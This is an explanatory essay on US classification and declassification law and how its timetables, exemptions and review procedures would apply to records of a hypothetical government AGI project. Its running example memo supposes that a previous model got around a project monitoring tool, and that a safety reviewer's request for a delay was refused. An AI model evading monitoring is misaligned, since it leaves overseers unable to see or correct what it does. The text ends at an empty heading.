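# Declassification timetables and the pace of AI development

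## How does a government record become secret in the United States?

United States officials keep information secret by classifying it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret when its disclosure could damage national security. Presidents set most of the rules by executive order, and the current ones come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Classified records of lasting historical value are generally declassified after 25 years, though agencies can keep some closed for longer. AI changes much faster than that, so if a government ran a secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, the public might first read its records long after anyone could act on them.

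Such a project has official backing. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made it the first of ten key recommendations, urging Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission, which Congress created to study the security implications of trade with China, defined AGI as systems that equal or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 members voted for the report. They also wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies through broad multiyear contracts, so private firms would presumably do much of the work.

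A commission's recommendation is not binding, but parts of the government's AI work are already becoming classified. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 memo from the president told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. In an executive order from the same month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House described advanced AI as a source of new national security considerations and told several departments to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI.

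Suppose that the United States has a state AGI project, and that in March 2027 its director signs a three-page memo approving a large training run. The memo gives the site and the number of chips, describes the training method, and summarizes tests in which the previous model got around one of the project's monitoring tools. Its last paragraph records that a safety reviewer asked for a two-month delay and the director refused.

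### The first decision

Under the Obama administration's order, the director can classify the information in this memo only if four conditions hold. The director must have "original classification authority", which is permission to declare something secret for the first time. The information must be owned, controlled or produced by the government, or produced for it. The information must also fall into one of eight listed categories. Finally, the director must judge that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

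None of these requirements would be much of an obstacle to classifying the memo. Work by a contractor counts as work for the government, so the involvement of private companies would not exempt the memo. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Together, these cover nearly everything in the memo. The order leaves nuclear weapons information to a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but makes no such exception for AI, so a state AGI project would follow the ordinary rules unless Congress wrote others.

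The three levels differ by the harm that the official expects from disclosure:

| Level | Expected result of unauthorized disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The order defines damage as harm to national defense or foreign relations, but it does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so two careful officials could read the March 2027 memo and choose different levels. Officials are supposed to leave a record unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and to choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about the level. An outsider cannot go to court over a breach of the first rule, because the order states that the rule creates no right to judicial review.

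Few people can make this first decision. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates hold the authority, and they can delegate it in writing. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations for fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Of these, 694 allowed classification up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and 4 only to Confidential. The Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, thinks many of these people do not need the authority. At one agency, none of the four officials who held it had used it in nearly 15 years.

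An engineer at a contractor would not normally have the authority to classify new information. If she writes something she believes should be classified, she must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

Once the director has decided, the memo must be marked with its classification level, who classified it, why, and a date or event that will end the secrecy. The markings must also show which portions are classified. The training method might be Top Secret, the number of chips Secret, and the paragraph about the refused delay unclassified. But if the reviewer's objection quotes the test results, the paragraph containing it is classified at the same level as those results.

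Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a new association that meets the standards for classification. For example, a page that combines a site's power contract, chip deliveries and job advertisements could be classified Secret even if all three were public.

### How one secret becomes many

Within days, other people will be writing about the training run. A budget analyst summarizes the memo, a security officer quotes it in a plan for the site, and somebody makes slides. The order's term for this is derivative classification, which means quoting or rewording already classified information in a new document and marking that document to match. It requires no original classification authority. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, people with a security clearance can generally do it.

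The writer has to carry over the markings from the source. If there are several sources, the new document takes the longest duration among them, so long time limits easily replace short ones. For example, if the director decided that the number of chips could become public in 2030, and the analyst combines it with an intelligence report marked as classified until 2052, the whole summary, including the number of chips, is marked as classified until 2052.

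Nearly all classification decisions are derivative, meaning that they copy an earlier decision to classify. In fiscal year 2017, the last year with public data, there were a little over 50,000 original decisions and nearly 50 million derivative ones, or roughly a thousand derivative decisions for each original one, according to *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2023), her testimony to a Senate committee for the Brennan Center for Justice.

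The copying is also sloppy. In fiscal year 2024, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents they looked at from five agencies. The sample was small, and four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, which makes it harder to work out later why a document is classified and when that should end, but doesn't mean the information was wrongly classified. Some documents also had the wrong duration of classification.

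### Classification guides

Agencies write classification guides so that analysts on a large project don't each work from whichever memo is at hand. A guide lists the elements of information about a subject and sets a classification level and duration for each. A guide for the imagined project might classify the number of chips in a training run as Secret for 10 years and training methods as Top Secret for 25. An official responsible for the program, or the agency's senior official for classification, must personally approve the guide and have the authority to classify at the highest level in it.

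With a guide in place, the March 2027 memo might not require an original decision. An assistant would look up each element in the guide, copy its classification level and declassification date, and give the memo to the director to sign. Whoever writes the guide would then make the choice that matters most for later readers, possibly in the project's first months, before anyone knows which of its secrets will soon stop being sensitive.

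More than 2,000 guides were in use when the order appeared. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists called them the "detailed operating instructions of the classification system", and had high hopes for a new requirement that agencies review them periodically and remove what no longer needs protection. Their quality is still poor, at least where inspectors have looked. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and found deficiencies in all but one. Two did not give a classification level for each element of information. Three lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much to the reader's judgment, and one did not properly specify when declassification should happen. At another agency the guide was fine, but none of the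 employees inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

### The ban on hiding wrongdoing

The Obama administration's executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, or to restrain competition. It also forbids classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

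The rule is strong on paper. Officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently break it can face a reprimand, suspension without pay or removal. Anyone with authorized access who believes in good faith that a marking is wrong may challenge it, and agencies must protect them from retribution.

However, the ban concerns motive, which is hard to prove when a legitimate reason is also available. If the safety reviewer's objection describes how the previous model evaded monitoring, the director can truthfully say that disclosure would reveal a vulnerability and that avoiding embarrassment is a side effect. The motive was more explicit in a 1947 memo, in which an Atomic Energy Commission official wrote that documents about radiation experiments on humans should be classified Secret if they might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Goitein cites the memo among many later examples, but it predates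 the present order by six decades, so it is better evidence of the temptation to misuse classification than of how well the current ban works.

According to Goitein, officials risk harsh penalties for failing to protect sensitive information, but nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying something wrongly. Goitein campaigns against excessive secrecy, but former insiders have also described widespread overclassification. A senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%, and a National Security Council official under Ronald Reagan thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. These guesses are far apart, but even 50% would mean a lot of needless secrecy.

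### Declassified does not mean public

People often treat "declassified" and "released" as the same thing. They also tend to assume that a leak ends a secret. The March 2027 memo could end up in any of these positions:

| Position | What has happened | Can the public read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declassified | Its classified status has ended, by an official's decision or on a set date | Not yet, unless an agency also releases it |
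| Released | An agency has made it public, perhaps with parts blacked out | Yes, apart from those parts |
| Unclassified but withheld | It has no classified status, but an agency keeps it back on other legal grounds | No |
| Leaked | Someone has disclosed it without authority | Perhaps, though officially it is still classified |

The government can lawfully withhold an unclassified record because the order leaves other protections in place, including privacy law and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request federal records. There is also a system for "controlled unclassified information", which needs safeguarding for reasons such as personal privacy or a company's proprietary interests. A project built on contracts with AI companies would produce plenty of it. The memo could lose its Top Secret marking and still be withheld because it describes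 a supplier's trade secrets.

Under the order, unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information. If a newspaper printed the leaked memo in full, the project's staff would still have to guard their own copies.

### Who can order a record open

The agency that made a record is usually the one that declassifies it. Within the agency, this can be done by the official who classified the record, if still in the same post, by a successor or supervisor with the right authority, or by someone to whom the agency has delegated the job in writing. Four other bodies also have a role, and their powers are quite different.

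The Oversight Office can issue binding directives and can require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order, but it cannot make an agency declassify a record that meets the order's standards for classification. An agency can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during the appeal. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the administration, while drafting the order, rejected a proposal to let the office's director unilaterally declassify wrongly classified records across the government.

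The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel can order declassification when someone appeals an agency's decision, and it can refuse an agency's request to exempt information from the 25-year rule. However, it cannot search an agency's files for records to open. Three of its six members represent the State, Defense and Justice Departments, and the other three represent the National Security Advisor, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Archives. The panel can also declassify only part of a document. In March 2026, it fully declassified four Navy reports on the invasion of Grenada but only portions of a CIA document on Iraqi weapons programs (Clark, 2026).

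The panel's rulings bind the whole government, and only the President can hear an appeal against them, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) requires agencies to rewrite their guides to match the panel's decisions, and a duration in a guide does not bind the panel. One successful appeal over the March 2027 memo could therefore change how the project marks every later document on the same point.

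The National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, can set the schedule for agencies to review one another's secrets in historical records, but it cannot declassify those records without the agencies that created them. Reformers had also asked for the center to have that power, which one official told the Federation of American Scientists was "a bridge too far".

The Public Interest Declassification Board can recommend that the President open particular records, but it cannot issue orders. The President appoints five of the board's nine members and congressional leaders appoint the other four, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The President makes the final decision on its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025).

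The President can also declassify any executive branch record directly. If the agency refused to declassify the March 2027 memo and the Appeals Panel disagreed, the President would make the final decision. At least in the early years, that may well be the same President who started the project.

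## When does a secret expire under the present rules?

Under section 1.5 of the Obama administration's order, the official who first classifies a piece of information must set a date or event for declassifying it, based on how long it will probably stay sensitive. When that date or event arrives, the information is automatically declassified. The better-known 25-year rule, in section 3.3, covers historically valuable records that are still classified after 25 years.

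### The date that the official chooses

If the official can't determine an earlier date or event for declassification, the default is 10 years from the decision to classify. The official can choose up to 25 years if the information is sensitive enough to require it. Information can stay classified longer only under narrow exceptions, mainly for human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

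The order sets no minimum period, so short dates are already lawful. The director who signs the March 2027 memo could mark the number of chips for declassification in December 2028, or on the day the training run ends, and keep the training method secret until March 2037. Tying declassification to an event suits AI fairly well, because nobody in March 2027 can know when a method will be out of date, but somebody has to notice when the event has happened. A government that wanted its AI records to open sooner could start by telling officials to pick earlier dates, without a new law or order.

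The duty to choose a date used to be weaker. The 2003 version of the White House's *Executive Order 12958*, which the present order replaced, only required officials to "attempt to establish" one.

Short dates are easy to undo, though. An official can extend one to as much as 25 years from the document's origin if the information still meets the standards for classification. Even after the date passes, an agency can reclassify information that it has not officially released. It must do so one document at a time, and the agency head, the deputy or the senior official for classification must take part in or direct the work. A December 2028 date on the memo would therefore be secure only once the agency had officially released the contents.

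### The 25-year rule

The backstop applies to records of "permanent historical value", meaning records the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, has decided to keep forever. Such a record loses its classified status on December 31 of the 25th year after it was created, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. For the March 2027 memo, that date is December 31, 2052.

This is a long wait even for ordinary politics. Nearly 25 years after the September 11 attacks, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) described the Board's continuing efforts to open two sets of records that the 9/11 Commission had compiled, including a summary of presidential intelligence briefings.

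A director's memo approving a major training run would probably count as permanent, but only about 8% of classified records do, according to *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (David, 2013), a history of the program in an archivists' journal. Temporary records can stay classified until their scheduled destruction. The rule doesn't cover records that the National Archives has not yet appraised. If a record is already more than 20 years old when the Archives decides it is permanent, the rule applies five years after that decision, according to *Automatic declassification*, the implementing regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules.

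This matters for a state AGI project because its most informative records may be training logs, test transcripts and saved versions of models, which are nothing like the files archivists are used to. The National Archives has started to address the question with new guidance on when agencies should preserve AI-related materials, though it acknowledges that no single approach fits every case (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*).

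When a contractor holds classified federal records, the agency must determine whether they are permanent. Until it does, the 25-year rule does not apply to them, and nobody may destroy them. If the project's safety tests stayed on a company's servers and no official made this determination, the tests would not be automatically declassified on December 31, 2052.

The order also permits several delays. Agencies often retire files in blocks, and the 25 years for every record in a block are counted from the date of the newest one. A block can span about ten years, so if the memo's block ran from 2027 to 2036, the memo would stay classified until the end of 2061. Agencies can take up to five more years for media that are hard to review, including electronic files that depend on obsolete software. A 2027 AI project's data could plausibly fit that description in 2052. Agencies can also take up to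 three years for records they overlooked and later discovered, and they get extra time for records that contain other agencies' secrets.

The possible dates for the memo are therefore quite far apart:

| Situation | When its classified status ends |
| --- | --- |
| The director chooses the end of the training run | When the run ends |
| The director can't determine an earlier date | March 2037 |
| The director chooses the maximum | March 2052 |
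| The 25-year rule applies | December 31, 2052 |
| The memo's file block runs to 2036 | December 31, 2061 |
| The agency obtains an exemption at 25 years | No later than December 31, 2077 |
| The agency obtains a further exemption at 50 years | No later than December 31, 2102 |

### Could an agency exempt AI records?

To keep a record secret past the 25-year date, an agency must show that releasing specific information "should clearly and demonstrably be expected" to cause one of nine results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Declassification Frequently Asked Questions* points out that this is a higher test than the one for classifying information in the first place. Each exemption has its own marking:

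| Marking | Expected result of release |
| --- | --- |
| 25X1 | Reveals an intelligence source or a relationship with a foreign service, or impairs an intelligence method that is in use, available or under development |
| 25X2 | Assists in developing, producing or using weapons of mass destruction |
| 25X3 | Impairs U.S. cryptologic systems or activities |
| 25X4 | Impairs the use of state-of-the-art technology in a U.S. weapon system |
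| 25X5 | Reveals military war plans that are still in effect |
| 25X6 | Seriously harms relations with a foreign government, or current diplomacy |
| 25X7 | Impairs the protection of the President and other officials |
| 25X8 | Seriously impairs current emergency plans, or reveals current vulnerabilities of national security systems |
| 25X9 | Violates a statute or treaty that does not allow declassification at 25 years |

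None of the nine categories mentions AI. An agency would have to fit its AI secrets into categories that officials wrote for other subjects, and many of these protect only information that is still current.

The weapons of mass destruction exemption is probably the broadest, because it does not require the technology to be current. An agency could claim it for a transcript in which a model gave useful help with a pathogen. It might also argue that the training method qualifies, since anyone who copied it could build a model that helps with such weapons. The second argument is much weaker, because the definition the order uses covers certain explosive, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, not AI itself. It would also be hard to show that a 2027 method would help anyone if better models were widely available by 2052. The number of chips would not qualify on any reasonable reading.

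The cryptology exemption also has no explicit time limit. It could cover records of a model breaking foreign codes or testing American ones. It would not cover a memo about general training just because the resulting model was good at cryptology. The agency would have to show how releasing the memo would impair a particular system or activity.

An agency can claim the exemption for weapon technology only if the technology is part of a U.S. weapon system and is still state of the art when the agency makes the claim. A model trained in 2027 would be very unlikely to qualify in 2052, though some technique from it might survive in a newer system.

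The exemption for current vulnerabilities is the hardest to reconcile with accountability. If the government still relied in 2052 on a monitoring tool like the one the previous model got around, the agency could reasonably argue that releasing the memo would reveal a current weakness. That argument would fail if the tool were long gone. The exemption would therefore be strongest if the project had never fixed the problem, which is when the public would most want to know about it.

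Foreign government information is not automatically exempt from the 25-year rule. The agency must show that release would seriously harm foreign relations or current diplomacy, and embarrassing an ally over something that happened 25 years ago will often fall short of that. Records from a multinational AGI project could be easier to keep classified. The order treats information that the United States produces under a joint arrangement as foreign government information if the arrangement requires confidentiality. If the project's founding treaty also barred members from declassifying records alone, the agency could use exemption 25X9, and the partners' agreement would effectively replace the 25-year rule.

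An intelligence agency might prefer the exemption for intelligence methods, which extends to methods "available for use". Storing an old model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, costs little even over decades, so the agency could say that the model was still available in 2052. It would also have to show that release would make the model less effective.

No exemption fits the last paragraph of the memo, about the safety reviewer and the refused delay. It should be declassified in 2052 even if the test results stay classified. It might not be, because the regulation encourages but does not require agencies to black out only the exempt parts of a document. When David wrote in 2013, every agency except the CIA was withholding a whole document under this program if a single word was still sensitive.

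### Who approves an exemption?

The agency must propose an ordinary exemption to the Appeals Panel between five years and one year before the deadline. For the memo, that window runs from the end of 2047 to the end of 2051. The agency must describe the information in detail, explain why it should stay classified longer, and name a new date or an event that others can verify. The panel can insist on an earlier date, and without its approval the records are declassified, according to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*.

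An agency can also ask to exempt a whole file series, meaning a set of records on one subject or function, if the contents "almost invariably" fall within the nine categories. This saves a lot of reviewing but also keeps many harmless records secret. The White House approved such exemptions for ten organizations in 1998. The CIA's covered 94.5 million pages, or 60% of its records subject to the rule. Aftergood (2006) reported in *NSA Declassification Plan* that the National Security Agency was then withholding 4.5 million old pages as a category because they related to "our core capabilities and vulnerabilities". An AGI project could describe most of its technical files in the same terms.

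In 1995 the FBI obtained the widest exemption, a permanent one for all of its records, on privacy grounds. It stopped relying on this exemption in 2006, after a preliminary review found that a blanket exemption was unnecessary. The bureau apparently received a much narrower one the same year.

An exemption from declassification at 25 years, whether for information or a file series, normally ends by December 31 of the 50th year. Information that would reveal a human source or a key design concept of a weapon of mass destruction can stay secret longer, and agencies can propose exempting other information "in extraordinary cases". The next limit is 75 years. An AI record would rarely stay secret that long, because a model's general ability to help design a weapon is not a design concept, although one of its answers might contain one.

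Classification can extend beyond 2102. The order prohibits classifying information indefinitely, but it allows an agency to propose another exemption at 75 years and sets no later limit if the Appeals Panel approves.

An agency usually seeks an exemption when a record is already old, but the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025) explains how an exemption can apply from the start. If the panel agrees, the agency can write an approved exemption into its classification guide, and staff can then mark a new record for up to 50 years on the day they create it. The agency must tell the panel that it plans to do this before the panel approves the exemption, and the information must still be in active use. The office reminds agencies that they may not do this automatically.

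With such a guide, the March 2027 memo and every summary that repeats the protected information could carry a 2077 declassification date from the day they were written. Nobody would have to ask in 2051 whether the information was still sensitive. A new AGI project would have some difficulty getting such a guide, since it would have no records within five years of the 25-year deadline and so seemingly nothing to propose for exemption. It would most likely rely on an exemption that an older agency already held, such as one for cryptology.

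### Nuclear secrets have no date

The 25-year rule does not apply to "Restricted Data", the legal category for information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. This information is secret as soon as someone creates it, even if no official decides to classify it. The practice goes back to the Manhattan Project, where all atomic-energy information was "born classified". According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until near the end of the Second World War, when they began considering what to release.

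The Atomic Energy Act provides for declassification but sets no deadline for deciding what to release. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires the responsible agency, now the Department of Energy, to review the data continuously and determine "from time to time" which of it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The test is reasonable and arguably looser than the 1946 version, which allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect defense and security.

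The regulation also prohibits automatic declassification of any document that contains nuclear information designated as Restricted Data or "Formerly Restricted Data", a related category that covers the military use of atomic weapons and is still classified despite its name. The whole document therefore has no automatic declassification date until the Department of Energy removes the designation.

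AI records could end up in this position under existing law. According to the Deseret News (2026), a bill called the ATOMIC Act would require national laboratory researchers to test the largest AI models for nuclear-related risks. Reports of such tests could easily contain weapons information. If the March 2027 memo quoted a model's answer about bomb design, the 25-year rule would not cover any of the memo, including the paragraph on the refused delay. The director could avoid this by putting the nuclear results in a separate annex.

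The law can also apply to private developers. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that a model that outputs instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources.

Congress could give AI research the same status. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they think doing so would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which is very hard to defend under the First Amendment.

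If such a law survived in court and copied the nuclear model closely, the director would no longer have to choose a date for the training method, and the 2052, 2077 and 2102 dates would no longer apply to it. The Appeals Panel would presumably have no say, because its powers come from the executive order. A company engineer's notes could also be secret before any official had seen them.

The effects would probably spread well beyond the project. After agencies mistakenly released some nuclear information in the 1990s, Congress required them to check every file series due for automatic declassification for nuclear data. Specially trained staff must review a series page by page unless the agency finds it "highly unlikely" to contain such data. David found that very few series seem to have avoided page-by-page review this way. AI is already part of the work of far more offices than nuclear weapons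 ever were, so a similar check for AI secrets could delay the release of a huge number of ordinary records.

In 2012 the Declassification Board noted that Formerly Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information, was often obsolete, but that historians found it extremely difficult to get any of it declassified. A legal duty to keep reviewing information evidently has less force than a deadline. Congress could make AI research secret from creation, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear information, and still set an expiry date, which the Act does not.

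### The deadline that kept moving

Before 1995, most classified records stayed secret indefinitely. In April of that year, an order by President Clinton introduced the 25-year rule and gave agencies five years to deal with the backlog. Permanent records from before 1975 would lose their classified status in April 2000, even if no one had reviewed them. The Oversight Office initially estimated that these records ran to over 1.5 billion pages.

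Many agencies took several years just to set up a program. Almost none would declassify even old and minor papers in bulk, so reviewers had to go through them. In November 1999, with much of the work unfinished, Clinton moved the deadline to October 2001, or to April 2003 for records that involved several agencies or intelligence sources and methods. In March 2003 President George W. Bush moved it again, to December 31, 2006, and extended it to records from before 1982.

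Bush's order also created new grounds for delay, and the delays could be combined. David gives the example of a 1962 roll of Army microfilm that also contained State Department information. It got five extra years because it was microfilm and three more because it involved a second agency, so its deadline was the end of 2014, when it would be 52 years old.

By the end of 2004, agencies had reviewed 1.4 billion pages and declassified over 1 billion, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President* (2005). They had another 155 million to deal with before the deadline. These figures make the program look somewhat more successful than it was. The 155 million excluded 174 million pages' worth of film, tape and similar media, for which the deadline was 2011, and agencies had until 2009 to act on 138 million pages that other agencies had referred to them. David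 also suspects that agencies counted some documents more than once and included pages that had never been classified.

The deadline took effect at the end of 2006, after what the History News Network's *U.S. to Declassify Secrets at Age 25* (2006) described as years of extensions sought by agencies. The Oversight Office's director told the Federation of American Scientists for *Automatic Declassification* that hundreds of millions of pages were declassified at the FBI alone, but stressed that this did not make them immediately available.

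The rule took effect more than six years late, but it seems to have worked far better than earlier methods, such as voluntary releases and requests from the public, which had opened only small quantities of records. Agencies declassified most of the billion pages before the deadline took effect, which suggests that a credible threat of automatic declassification got them to do reviews they would otherwise have put off.

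Agencies then fell behind on the 2009 deadline for referrals, and the Obama administration replaced it with a limit of up to three years from each referral. The new order also introduced the 50-year limit for most exempt records. By then the National Archives had a backlog of an estimated 400 million pages at its College Park site, and the President told the new National Declassification Center to process them all by the end of 2013.

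## How quickly can an outsider get a classified record released?

Anyone who doesn't want to wait 25 years for a classified record can request it in two main ways. Mandatory declassification review makes an agency check whether a particular record still needs to be secret, but a case can take nearly two years to reach anyone outside the agency. A FOIA request is supposed to be much faster and lets the requester go to court, but the law exempts properly classified information.

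In August 2026 a nonprofit filed a FOIA request for the government's rules for reviewing new AI models before their release. It sued within a month. The government answered 12 weeks after the request, which is quick, but withheld every page.

### Asking for a particular record

Section 3.5 of the White House's order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) provides for mandatory declassification review. A requester has to describe the document precisely enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. "The director's March 2027 memo approving a large training run" would probably be specific enough, but "everything about safety problems at the project" probably wouldn't. The procedure therefore suits people who already know that a record exists, such as a historian with a footnote or a journalist with a source. Even then, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that the record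 exists if that fact is itself classified.

Some information is excluded from the procedure. The IT Law Wiki lists operational files that are exempt from FOIA, information in pending litigation, anything the agency has reviewed in the past two years, and information from the incumbent President. The last exclusion also covers White House staff, so if they ran a state AGI project directly, outsiders could not use this procedure to get their memos until the President left office, at the earliest. FOIA would not help much either. The National Security Archive's guide explains that the President is not an agency under that law, and courts treat the President's closest advisers the same way.

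Suppose instead that an ordinary agency runs the project and a journalist asks for the March 2027 memo on June 1, 2027. The deadlines come from eCFR's *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions* and the Information Security Oversight Office's August 2026 notice on appeals. The dates below assume the agency takes all the time it is allowed and then refuses, and the journalist files each appeal as soon as she can.

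| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency makes its first decision | One year | June 1, 2028 |
| The agency decides the journalist's internal appeal | 180 days | November 28, 2028 |
| The Appeals Panel's staff notify the agency that she has appealed further | 30 days | December 28, 2028 |
| The agency sends the panel the information it needs | 60 days | February 26, 2029 |
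| The panel votes | No limit | Unknown |
| If it loses, the agency head can petition the President | 60 days from receiving the decision | Unknown |

The panel might first see the whole file in February 2029, almost two years after the director signed the memo. That could happen later, because an agency that misses the 60-day deadline only has to explain why and say when it will send the material. Once the panel has the file, a majority of the members present can overturn the agency's decision, in whole or in part. The information stays classified until a final decision is made to declassify it.

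The requester also has deadlines, which are easy to miss. She must appeal to the panel within 60 days of the agency's final decision or, if the agency never answers, within 60 days of the date when it should have. In the second case, she gets no notice that the 60 days have begun. A requester at MuckRock News, a site that helps people file records requests, appealed to the FBI in August 2021. The FBI had 180 days to answer, and they ran out the following February without a reply. When he wrote to the panel in December 2023, the panel, ISCAP (2023), rejected his appeal the next day because he was far outside the 60-day window.

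### More than 1,200 appeals are waiting

In August 2026 the Appeals Panel had over 1,200 appeals pending, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline, and many requesters had never received even a first decision. The office's account doesn't include the success rate or the usual wait, so a new requester can't tell from it whether the panel is likely to take months or years.

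The office's notice, which took effect that month, is meant to reduce the backlog of appeals. The panel's staff will look for appeals where one ruling on a category of information could settle several cases. Requesters can also write to point out that an earlier ruling is relevant to their case, and agencies must report other pending cases that a new ruling might affect. This could work well for AI records, since a project's staff would repeat the same few secrets in many documents.

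I am less sure about the other main reform, which lets the panel send a case back to an agency that never answered.

An agency can gain time by not answering a request, because the panel may send an unanswered case back to it. The agency then gets a second period as long as the first, plus 30 days for the panel's staff to notify it. If the agency had ignored the journalist's request, she could have gone to the panel in June 2028. If the panel had then voted on September 1 to send the case back, the agency might have had until October 2029 to make its first decision. She could have appealed to the panel in February 2029 if the agency had refused her request on time.

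The notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline, although the panel's staff will track these cases. The reform makes some sense because a six-member panel can hardly do the first review of more than 600 cases that agencies neglected, and the agencies know their own records better. But the returned cases stay on the docket with a new status, and someone still has to decide them.

### When the public interest outweighs the harm

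An agency can also declassify information that still meets the standards for classification. Section 3.1(d) of the 2009 order presumes that such information needs protection, but allows for exceptional cases in which the public interest in disclosure outweighs the likely damage to national security. The agency head or senior classification official decides whether it does.

In the March 2027 memo, the obvious candidate for withholding is the account of how the previous model got around a monitoring tool. An official could reasonably withhold or release it. Publishing it could help someone exploit the same weakness, but it could also warn other developers who rely on similar tools and inform Congress that the project was about to train a larger model without having solved the problem.

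Outsiders can't do much with this provision. A requester can raise it, but the decision is discretionary and the provision creates no right that a court could enforce. The official who decides might also have approved the training run. The provision is more useful to an agency head who already wants to publish a warning, because it gives them a lawful way to do so without arguing that the information is harmless.

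### How FOIA compares

The two procedures differ mainly in their deadlines and in who can overrule the agency:

| | Mandatory declassification review | FOIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Classified information | Agency records in any format, classified or not |
| What a request looks like | Identifies a particular document or set of material | Can ask for any records that answer a question, if the description is reasonable |
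| First deadline | One year | 20 business days, or 10 calendar days to decide whether to expedite |
| If the agency misses it | Appeal to the Appeals Panel | Sue in federal court |
| Who can overrule the agency | The Appeals Panel, then the President | A federal judge, then higher courts |

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that FOIA's exemption for classified information applies only if an executive order authorizes secrecy in the interest of national defense or foreign policy and the information is "in fact properly classified" under that order. In principle, a "Secret" stamp is not enough, and a judge can ask whether officials followed the rules. In practice, judges usually give a lot of weight to officials' predictions of harm. The Appeals Panel's members work with classified information themselves and may be more willing to disagree with officials.

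As a stronger remedy for delay, judges can order an agency to produce records it has improperly withheld. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has also explained that an agency must release the non-exempt parts of a record unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt parts.

The Appeals Panel won't take an appeal while a federal court has a case about the same information, or if a court or the panel has reviewed access to it in the past two years. Someone who sues under FOIA and loses may therefore have to wait another two years before appealing to the panel.

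### The AI review framework

Executive Order 14409 on AI security, issued June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for AI developers. The benchmarking process also sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the framework, developers can find out whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

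The order does not designate the framework as classified, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it either, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out.

The order also rules out using this section as authority for mandatory licensing. Developers may still have felt some pressure. On June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

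On August 3 an official said the White House's AI framework was complete but would not describe its contents. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes the official as saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on August 4 the White House went through the framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others.

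Nolan's sources still disclosed some of the contents. They described a framework for closed-source models that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, but said it did not clearly define either condition. It apparently left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies, and they could not check the rules to see whether this was likely.

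More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Other official information about AI models may also be getting harder to find. In a June letter, a senator cited reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government, had been told to stop publishing its findings (U.S. Senate, 2026).

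### The request and the lawsuit

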